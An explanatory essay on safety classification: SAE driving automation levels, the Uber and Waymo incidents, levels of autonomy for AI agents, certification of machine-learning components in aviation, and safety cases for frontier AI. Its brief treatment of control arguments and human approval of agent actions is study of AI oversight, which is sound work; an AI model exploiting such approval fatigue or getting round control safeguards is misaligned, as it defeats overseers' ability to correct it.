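The operator's job, however, was much like a Level 2 driver's. She had to watch the road throughout and step in if the system made a mistake. If a sensor failed, Uber's system also handed back control at the same moment as it sounded an alert, whereas even a Level 3 feature has to keep driving for several seconds. The Level 4 classification describes the product Uber hoped to build and leaves out the fact that safety that night depended on one person's attention.

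The ODD would not have given much warning either, because an ODD defines where a system is supposed to work but doesn't show that it does. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph, on most city and rural roads, by day or night, and in most weather. The Volvo had been travelling at 45 mph on a mapped route, and the road was dry and lit. The crash therefore happened within the conditions for which Uber had approved the system.

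### Level 2 cars and their drivers

Uber's operator was in the car to supervise a system still in development. Customers have the same duty when they use a Level 2 feature, and marketing can obscure it. In a draft connected with the Tempe investigation, NTSB (2019) warned that the public may find SAE's levels hard to relate to, and that brand names such as Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist can increase confusion about how much the car does.

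SAE has tried to make the driver's duty to supervise clearer. In a one-page chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells users of Level 1 and 2 features that they "must constantly supervise" them. The 2026 edition drops the short label "partial driving automation" and describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". It adds that these plain descriptions are not the formal definitions. SAE also advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to one that performs only part of the driving.

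Better wording helps drivers who have misunderstood their job, but not those who understand it and stop paying attention after an uneventful half hour. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised J3016 for not requiring Level 2 and Level 3 cars to check whether the person is able to do their part. The 2021 text supports his reading. SAE notes there that monitoring the user is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, to counter misuse and over-reliance, but does not require it.

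Koopman also objects to letting a manufacturer's stated intention determine the level. If a law regulates only Levels 3 and above, a company that wants to test an ambitious system on public roads has a reason to call it Level 2 and let its customers supervise. Koopman has proposed categories for the public based on what the driver has to do rather than on how tasks are divided within the technology.

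SAE's general answer is that J3016 should stay at the level of basic definitions. In an interview published as *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a representative of the effort compared J3016 to a constitution, with other SAE groups working out the details for specific areas. He said he hoped that working with ISO would reduce some of the early criticism. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a retrospective that SAE published for the document's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began with technical terms and later covered the roles of people more fully.

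The revisions address misreadings of the levels, which is a reasonable aim for a vocabulary, but they leave Koopman's two main objections largely in place. A carmaker can still sell a Level 2 feature that does a poor job of keeping drivers attentive without contradicting J3016, and it still chooses the feature's level itself. Only a regulator or a separate safety standard can change that.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

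Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in limited areas, which fits Level 4. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

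Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July, but the DMV found that the company's cars continued to enter construction zones.

Waymo's crash record is nonetheless very good. By the company's own analysis, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The advantage varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San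 Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

The ban and the crash figures are compatible. The 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and freeways may account for a small share of the miles because the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. The recent incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. A car that enters a closed work zone can seriously endanger workers without hitting anyone. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also cautioned in Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect the current system.

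The SAE level doesn't help resolve any of this. Waymo's cars were Level 4 before the ban and remain Level 4 on city streets, and a failure at a construction site does not change the level under SAE's rules.

The operational design domain (ODD) is more useful here. SAE's examples allow two ways of handling roadworks. A maker can exclude them from the ODD, in which case the system has to detect that it is about to leave its permitted conditions and perform the fallback. Or the maker can include them, and a car that gets stuck can request a path around the site from a remote assistant. If a car drives into a closure, an investigator would need to know which approach the maker took. If roadworks were excluded, the car failed to detect the limit of its ODD, and the remedy is better detection. If they were included, the car failed at a task it was supposed to manage, and the remedy is better driving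 within the ODD.

California's decision resembled a change of ODD. The DMV barred Waymo's cars from one type of road until the company can show that they safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It left their level of automation unchanged and let them keep driving on other roads.

### From a vocabulary to law

The US Department of Transportation used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, published in September 2016. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking later credited the policy's use of the levels with making J3016 the de facto global standard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the concept of the operational design domain (ODD) to the same policy. The first edition of J3016 had called this idea "driving mode", a term SAE later rejected as imprecise. SAE and the government may therefore have influenced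 each other.

The policy adopted SAE's categories but included no test of safety. After the Tempe crash, NTSB noted that the federal road safety agency had issued three versions of its guidance, none of which provided a way to evaluate an automated driving system. Some states had written their own testing rules because there were no detailed federal ones. SAE observes that some state laws define "autonomous" in a way that roughly matches Level 3 and above, so the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 can also be a legal one.

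China has gone further by attaching binding requirements to the levels. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the government released the final text of GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. In June 2026, an international regulation on automated driving also won formal approval. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind.

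A mandatory standard can use the levels to define which vehicles it covers and then set the safety requirements itself. This is a sound use of J3016, since SAE intends it partly to answer questions of scope in laws and regulations. The weakness is that the manufacturer assigns the level. A regulator can reduce this problem by considering how the company tests and sells a feature as well as the level it declares.

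### Levels for AI models and agents

AI researchers have borrowed the idea of numbered levels for systems unrelated to driving. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a scale in *Levels of AGI*. They credited the driving levels and hoped their own would similarly provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

Their main scale also runs from 0 to 5, but it measures performance. A "competent" system at Level 2 does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one at Level 3 matches the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one at Level 5 outperforms everyone. The researchers also classified each system as narrow or general, so a chess program could be superhuman at one task while a chatbot was only "emerging" across many.

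The numbers on the two scales look the same but measure different things. Morris and colleagues ranked systems by how well they perform, whereas SAE sorts features by who does which part of the driving, not by quality. A second scale in the same paper covers the division of work between people and machines, running from "no AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The researchers noted that people may prefer a lower level of autonomy for some tasks, including for safety reasons, even when a model is capable of more.

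Neither scale has a full equivalent of the ODD. The distinction between narrow and general systems describes how broad a system's abilities are but does not limit where they may be used. Morris and colleagues deliberately rated what a system could do rather than how people deploy it. That makes sense for measuring scientific progress, because keeping a model in a laboratory does not make it less capable, but it leaves out much of what matters for judging risk. A model that matches the median professional on average might still fail badly on one kind of medical question, and a hospital could not tell this from the model's level.

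*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, is closer to SAE's approach. Like SAE, the three researchers treated the level as a design choice, not a measure of ability. They proposed five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. An approver steps in only when the agent reaches a risky decision or gets stuck, and an observer can do little more than watch and press an emergency stop.

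They also defined the level independently of the agent's environment. An agent that needs approval for risky steps would be at the same level whether it was tidying a copy of a company's files or moving money between live accounts. To account for the environment, Feng and colleagues proposed an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and surroundings. This resembles SAE's practice of pairing a level with an ODD, except that an outside body would issue the certificate.

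The pairing is harder to achieve for an agent than for a car. SAE expects every Level 3 and Level 4 feature to detect the limits of its ODD and operate only within them. Uber's software could enforce at least one such limit, since it would not start away from a mapped route. A developer can likewise restrict which files and tools an agent may use. But a general-purpose model accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and nobody knows the full range of requests it handles reliably.

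Fallback also depends on whether the person responsible for it is paying attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and is nearly always right, the user may start to approve requests without reading them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road while still assigned to do so.

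## Certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning

Aviation regulators limit how often aircraft systems may fail, whereas SAE's driving levels set no limit on how often a car may crash. A manufacturer must meet the aviation limits before an airliner can carry passengers, and usually does so by following documents from SAE and RTCA. These documents are written on the assumption that engineers have designed every part of a system themselves, which is not true of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

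### From hazard to line of code

The regulations contain little technical detail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Three documents provide most of the detail. SAE ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, SAE ARP4761A gives methods for assessing their safety, and RTCA DO-178C covers software. EUROCAE publishes European counterparts, and US and European regulators accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their rules. None of the three is binding by itself. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of ARP4754B, also contains only recommendations.

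A safety team first lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one failed. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level, from A to E, and the level determines how much work the software team has to do. For large airliners, the scheme looks like this:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that tests must exercise |
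|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Below 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | B | Below 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | Below 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | Below 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | None | 0 | None |

The level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, suggests that Level D may be enough for a small drone even if a failure could cause loss of control, because society accepts more risk with small drones than with scheduled passenger flights.

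A landing gear warning shows how the software team works. The system requirement might be to sound a horn if the aircraft descends below 800 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, such as reading the altitude ten times a second and comparing it with 800 feet. They link each small requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it, so that an auditor can trace the links in either direction. If the auditor finds a line of code with no requirement behind it, the team must justify or remove it. At Level A, the tests must also include one pair of cases in which changing only the altitude changes the outcome, and another in which changing only the position of the wheels does.

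All of this depends on the first step, rating how severe each failure would be, because careful coding cannot make up for an underrated hazard. Boeing underrated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down, by classifying it as a "major" failure. The software worked as specified, but it acted on data from a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

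### One failure in a billion flight hours

The target for catastrophic failures comes from regulators' guidance on large airliners. Judging from past records, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours from all systems combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a target of one in a billion flight hours. The hundred was a convenient assumption, so the target is only approximate.

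A manufacturer cannot demonstrate this rate by flying the aircraft. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

> e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

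One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand would need 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required flying time to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, testing would have to start again after every change to the software. A more realistic test of 3,000 hours without a failure supports only the claim that failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours.

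For hardware that wears out, engineers can calculate very low failure rates by combining measured ones. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This does not work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. DO-178C therefore does not assign software a failure rate. Regulators instead accept that a team has taken enough care over a Level A function if it has met the Level A objectives.

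Critics object that a rigorous process does not prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The table supports their objection. Level A has just two more objectives than Level B, although it also requires more independent checking, and nobody has shown that this difference makes software a hundred times more reliable. Defenders can point to the good service record of software developed this way. But even a popular type of airliner may fly only a few hundred million hours in its lifetime, so the record can reveal a bad process but cannot confirm so low a failure rate. The record is also weaker evidence about new software that differs from the old, as machine learning does.

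### What a learned component changes

In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, with members from industry, regulators and universities. Its first publication, in April 2021, was a 61-page statement of concerns, called AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE. SAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used to certify AI. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the committee's concerns and explains the engineering behind them. All three work for manufacturers (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace) that would benefit from a workable route to approval.

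Suppose a company wants a camera system that warns pilots of animals and vehicles on the runway. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to specify in advance what the software must do. They could do this in a sentence for the landing gear horn, but no one can write a full set of rules for which patterns of pixels are a deer. Labelled photographs of deer have to make up much of the specification instead, so a missing or mislabelled photograph is a specification error.

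Existing standards also rely on a design that other engineers can read. The committee's slides describe conventional software as made "by humans for humans". A neural network's design consists largely of its weights, and no particular weight is responsible for recognizing deer. The team therefore cannot link parts of the network to requirements as it would with lines of code, and an auditor cannot look for parts that serve no purpose.

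Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly a team has tested its software, also stops being useful for neural networks. In ordinary software, a line that no test has run shows where testing is incomplete. In a neural network, almost every neuron helps compute every answer, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

Safety teams normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, but the FAA warns that a designer may not be able to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour in advance. Test results are also harder to generalise for learned components than for ordinary code. If a test shows that a horn works at 700 feet, an engineer can read the code and see that it will also work at 710. A neural network, however, may recognise a deer in one photograph and miss it in another that looks almost the same to a person.

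Engineers train the network on powerful computers but install a converted version on a small processor in the aircraft. The conversion can slightly change the network's outputs, so good laboratory results may not hold in the aircraft.

Some engineers think people exaggerate how much machine learning differs from earlier aircraft systems. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace argued on a panel for judging a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it was built. Ford pointed out that his company trains its networks before installation and then freezes them, so the same input always gives the same output. By contrast, the EUROCAE committee's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic". Ford is right about frozen networks. But a frozen network that misses a deer in an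 image will miss it every time it receives that image, and repeatability does not help a regulator predict what the network will do with a scene nobody has tested.

The FAA takes a position between these two. It regards the software and hardware that run a trained network as entirely traditional, and expects engineers to trace them to a description of the network in the usual way. The trace from that description to what the aircraft needs is missing.

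### The draft standard, step by step

The committee is writing a standard to fill this gap, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation for the FAA, describes the seventh draft, whose details may still change. The draft leaves ARP4754B and DO-178C as they are and adds a layer between them for the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the runway camera, the constituent would include both the network and the program that crops and brightens each image, since a fault in either could cause the system to miss a deer.

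The company would start with the usual hazard assessment. If the pilots were still watching the runway themselves, the safety team might rate a missed warning as major, which would make the function Level C. If the system braked the aircraft without the pilots, the team might choose Level B. The company then couldn't use the new standard, because its first issue covers functions only up to Level C.

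Next, the company writes requirements for the constituent, including how well it must perform and under what conditions. The company might specify that the system works by day and night and in rain but not in fog, and that it misses no more than one large animal in 1,000 at a distance of 800 metres. These conditions form an operational design domain, as they do for an automated car.

The next step, data management, is where the draft departs furthest from ordinary software practice. The company defines quality criteria, collects and prepares images, and divides them into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network. They reserve the test set for the final check, because a network can score well on familiar images without having learned to recognise animals.

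The images also have to represent the conditions in the requirements. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the panel that developers must prove this for factors such as weather, lighting and geometry. If every picture of snow came from one airport, the network might perform badly in snow elsewhere. Unrepresentative data can also affect people unequally. The FAA gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others, and treats this as a safety problem because the system must work for all pilots.

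The arithmetic of flight testing also applies to images. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one animal in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, and thirty frames of the same deer count as roughly one encounter. Jon Damush of uAvionix told the panel that Iris Automation, which makes systems for avoiding other aircraft, had flown more than 17,000 encounters to train its algorithms. Even if Iris had saved all of them for a final test and the system had passed every one, the results would only have supported a claim that it misses fewer than about one in 5,700. That is far from one in a billion, which helps to explain why the committee has begun with less critical functions.

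The engineers then build, train and optimise the network, and check their work in two ways. Validation, in the aviation sense, establishes that the requirements are correct and complete, and has little to do with the validation set used in machine learning. For example, a requirement that mentions only large animals would be incomplete, because a flock of geese could also damage an engine. Verification establishes that the datasets, the data processing and the trained network meet the requirements. A network that misses too many deer would fail verification.

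Once the network has passed, the company converts it for the aircraft's computer and develops the surrounding software and hardware under DO-178C and DO-254, respectively. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot check individual software or hardware items to confirm that the installed network still behaves like the trained one, so they have to compare the two after putting the parts together. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. The draft has one V for the model and another for its installation, so the committee calls the process W-shaped.

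The committee says in its slides that a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. This is less strict than it sounds, because a runway camera that misses one deer in 1,000 can count as correct if the company's requirement allows it. Much therefore depends on whether that limit is sensible. Unlike the process standard IEEE 7000, however, the draft ties its objectives to an outside hazard assessment, and a company cannot relax them by ranking safety below another value.

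### Limits and delays

The first issue covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that keep learning in service. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups in the committee are working on. Leaving out human factors is a serious omission for the runway camera, because pilots who get used to reliable warnings may look out of the window less.

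The standard, ED-324, is late. An SAE ballot that closed on 7 April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE held a public consultation that August. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Reports with use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

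Seven years after the committee began, a manufacturer still has no finished standard to follow, even for a Level D function, so it has to agree with a regulator on what evidence will be enough.

### The European and US regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both want to begin with frozen models and less critical functions, and both hold a learned component to the full assurance level of its function. But they have worked in opposite orders, with EASA starting from general guidance and the FAA from individual projects.

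| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| How it sorts AI | By the human's role, from Level 0 to Level 3 | By whether the system still learns in service |
| Route for early applicants | Special conditions and review items based on its concept papers | Issue papers written for each project |
| First applications | Assistance to people and cooperation with them, at assurance level C or below | Simple functions, for example at assurance level D |
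| Position in 2026 | General AI rules proposed, rules for each area of aviation to follow | Existing rules apply, with new methods agreed project by project |
| Main concern about the draft standard | It may come too late to support EASA's rules | It emphasises the development process over the finished model |

EASA's AI levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by helping a crew compare diversion airports. At Level 2, the system decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators may trust a system too much or too little.

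The agency's central idea is "learning assurance", planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process until the component meets its requirements. Developers must also calculate a limit on how far performance on new data could fall below performance on the test data. This limit is valuable, but it normally assumes that the new data come from the same conditions as the old data, so it would not cover a runway camera used at an airport unlike any in its training set.

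EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, partly to implement the EU's AI Act in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a third concept paper (EASA, 2026) for comment, which extends its guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA is therefore exploring systems that the delayed industry standard does not yet cover.

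The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has pressed EASA to keep its demands high. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association argued that calling a system AI does not make a lower level of control or understanding acceptable.

The FAA's best-known project involves a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network and chose a Level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and methods, and its test results. The two sides then agreed on what would count as compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year and aimed to test the route to certification, not to offer pilots anything new.

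This precedent was set under favourable conditions, because Collins already had a conventional calculation to compare the network against and its engineers could generate as many test cases as they liked. The maker of a runway camera has no formula for recognising deer and would have to collect and label examples. The Collins case shows that the FAA will approve evidence for a neural network, but it gives little indication of how much evidence a vision system would need.

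The FAA's doubts about the draft standard repeat the old objection to DO-178C, that a good process does not prove a good product. In meetings with industry, the agency has described measurements that it wants for each trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- how large an error to expect in use;
- how confident the developer can be in that estimate;
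- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA is right to want these figures, because auditors cannot read a network as they can read code, which makes a record of the process weaker evidence. But the process records are still necessary. A developer that has let test images get into the training set will report excellent results, and only its data-handling records would reveal the mistake. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets would be wise to keep both kinds of evidence.

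The FAA is also studying a more flexible approach with NASA. A developer would argue, in something like a safety case, that the system's designers have understood what it should do, that it does this correctly, and that it does nothing else that is unacceptably harmful. The FAA expects the last property, which it calls innocuity, to be the hardest to establish for AI.

The two agencies also describe AI differently. EASA writes of cooperation and collaboration between humans and AI. The FAA avoids such language because it could blur who is responsible, which matters after an accident. It insists that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. A crew that thinks of the system as a colleague may assume it has noticed what a colleague would notice. The FAA wants the designer to state exactly which tasks the system performs and to take responsibility for them.

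Neither agency has a settled method for the most critical functions. In 2024 the FAA thought that shared methods for these might be possible in three to five years, and that systems that learn in service would take longer. It also planned to release position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026. None was open for comment on 28 September 2026, when the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on three years of research, still described uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

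### Run-time assurance

A designer who limits the harm a learned component can do may not have to prove that the component is highly reliable. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor tracks the aircraft while the learned component operates. If the aircraft gets close to a dangerous state, the monitor switches control to a conventional backup. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup with the usual methods because both are simple. ASTM International, another standards organisation, already publishes F3269, a practice for this type of design.

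For example, a learned system might steer an aircraft along a taxiway, where it must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. The monitor measures the distance by satellite navigation, and the backup applies the brakes. Suppose the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the brakes take four seconds to stop the aircraft. It could drift another 4.5 metres in that time, so the monitor must trigger the brakes by 3.5 metres. A limit of 1 metre would leave more room for error but might stop the aircraft for every harmless wobble.

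The method is attractive because it lowers the reliability that the network itself must demonstrate. If the steering network made a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup failed to catch one error in a million, an uncaught error would happen about once in a billion hours. The company could test the network's error rate with 3,000 hours of driving. The rate for the monitor and backup still requires strong evidence, so the monitor has to be simple enough to analyse. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If the monitor used the same camera as the network, a muddy lens could make both fail.

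The FAA treats run-time assurance as a promising subject for research and has raised three questions about it: whether the designer has chosen the right signs of danger for the monitor to check, how confident a regulator can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup is not always in charge if it can guarantee safety. The last question has a good answer for the taxiing aircraft, because the backup can only stop the aircraft, which would never move if the backup were always in charge. The backup's task is harder in flight, where the aircraft cannot stop and the backup needs a safe manoeuvre for every situation in which it might take over.

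Run-time assurance works less well for perception. A monitor can detect that an aircraft is leaving the centreline, but it cannot detect that the runway camera has missed a deer unless something else, such as radar, picks up the animal. A radar good enough to check every warning might also make the camera unnecessary. Joby's automated flight system uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand said that such functions need guardrails that detect a fault, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. These guardrails protect against a camera that stops working or produces nonsensical output, but they may not detect an error when the system assigns high confidence to a plausible but wrong result.

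### AIAA's part

AIAA has done much less than SAE, RTCA and EUROCAE to define what a manufacturer must show, and none of the documents in the approval process described here comes from it. Its work on AI has mostly consisted of convening and teaching engineers. In 2016 its committee on intelligent systems published a roadmap of research needs for AI in aerospace, including ways to verify and certify systems that adapt. AIAA has since offered panels and courses on these problems, which can help because few people in the field understand both neural networks and certification.

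## The safety case and its adoption by AI labs

The FAA is studying an approach with NASA in which a developer argues for a system's safety instead of working through fixed objectives. This resembles an older method, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer chooses the argument and must persuade someone else that it holds. This makes the method attractive for general-purpose AI models, because there is no agreed list of objectives for them.

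The safety case comes mainly from regulators and safety engineers, many of them in Britain, and AI labs adopted it from them. None of the four engineering societies invented it.

### A small example

Suppose a doctors' surgery wants a language model to sort the messages patients send through its website into urgent and routine. Doctors answer urgent messages within an hour, while receptionists read the routine ones by the end of the day and pass on anything worrying. The main hazard is that the model marks an urgent message as routine.

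| Part | Purpose | In the surgery's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the developer wants others to accept | The sorter is acceptably safe for this surgery's website messages |
| Context | Fixes the use, the setting and the terms | Adults writing in English on weekdays; "acceptably safe" means at most one late urgent message every two years |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The sorter rarely misses an urgent message, and receptionists catch most of those it misses |
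| Evidence | Supplies test results, records and analyses | The sorter missed 6 of 3,000 urgent messages in a test; receptionists caught 184 of 200 that the surgery planted in the routine queue |

The surgery receives about 1,000 urgent messages a year. The sorter would miss 0.2% of them, and receptionists would overlook 8% of those:

> 1,000 × (6 ÷ 3,000) × (16 ÷ 200) = 0.16 late messages a year

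That is about one every six years, well within the limit. But a reviewer might object that the planted messages were typical emergencies, such as chest pain, whereas the sorter probably misses vaguely worded ones that receptionists would miss too. If the surgery repeated the trial with messages like the six the sorter missed, and receptionists caught only half, the estimate would rise to one late message a year. That is twice the limit, so the claim would fail. The surgery could then ask a nurse to read the routine queue, or give up on the sorter.

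A checklist would probably not have exposed this problem, because the surgery could truthfully have ticked any boxes about testing the sorter and training its staff. A test report would show six misses in 3,000, but not whether that is good enough or what happens to those six patients. The safety case links the test result to what happens to patients, which gives the reviewer a specific step to challenge.

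The surgery also has to keep the case up to date. If the supplier changes the model, tests of the old model are no longer good evidence about the new one. If three urgent messages are delayed during the first year, something in the argument is probably wrong, whatever the tests found.

### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations in 1992 required them for offshore oil and gas installations, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety engineers have since brought the method to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

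The method suits British regulation, which often sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how it will meet it. The usual goal is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it gains. Setting goals lets operators use new technology without waiting for a committee to write rules for it, but the regulator needs enough expertise to find the flaws in an argument that the operator wrote in its own favour.

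A safety case for an aircraft or a power station can be very long, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. A common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Timothy Kelly set out in a 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York. Claims appear as "goals", and a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one. Each branch should end in a "solution", which points to test results or other data, so a reader can see which branches lack evidence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

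UL 4600, which UL first published in 2020, brought safety cases to autonomous vehicles. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, the critic of SAE's driving levels. A company that follows UL 4600 must build a safety case for its vehicle and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the company has to consider, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

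UL 4600 also requires a company to measure whether the assumptions in its safety case remain true on the road. If a robotaxi company's case assumes that its cars recognise closed construction zones, and the cars keep driving into them, the company has to revise the case even if nobody has been hurt.

### The move to frontier AI

Two papers in 2024 did much to introduce the method to people who work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the first, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the part-by-part failure analysis that safety engineers use for aircraft and other systems. They sorted the arguments that a developer might make into four kinds:

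- Inability: the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: safeguards around the system would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even if it could cause one.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

The surgery could use an inability argument for many dangers, because a program that can only output "urgent" or "routine" cannot help anyone build a weapon. A lab with a general-purpose model can no longer use that argument once the model becomes capable enough. It then has to rely on one of the other three arguments, which are harder to support with tests.

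Later in 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that both companies and governments could use the method. They thought developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. Frontier models are opaque and have open-ended uses, which makes their harms hard to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers helped write templates for particular arguments, including the argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues presented the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and to support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies.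 They also listed open questions about how to build a safety case.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic require

Google DeepMind (2025) made a safety case a condition of general release for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The current version of that policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps a similar rule. The company tests whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give people with modest resources substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, staff add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and supplement the assessment with a safety case. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the rule also covers high-risk use inside the company.

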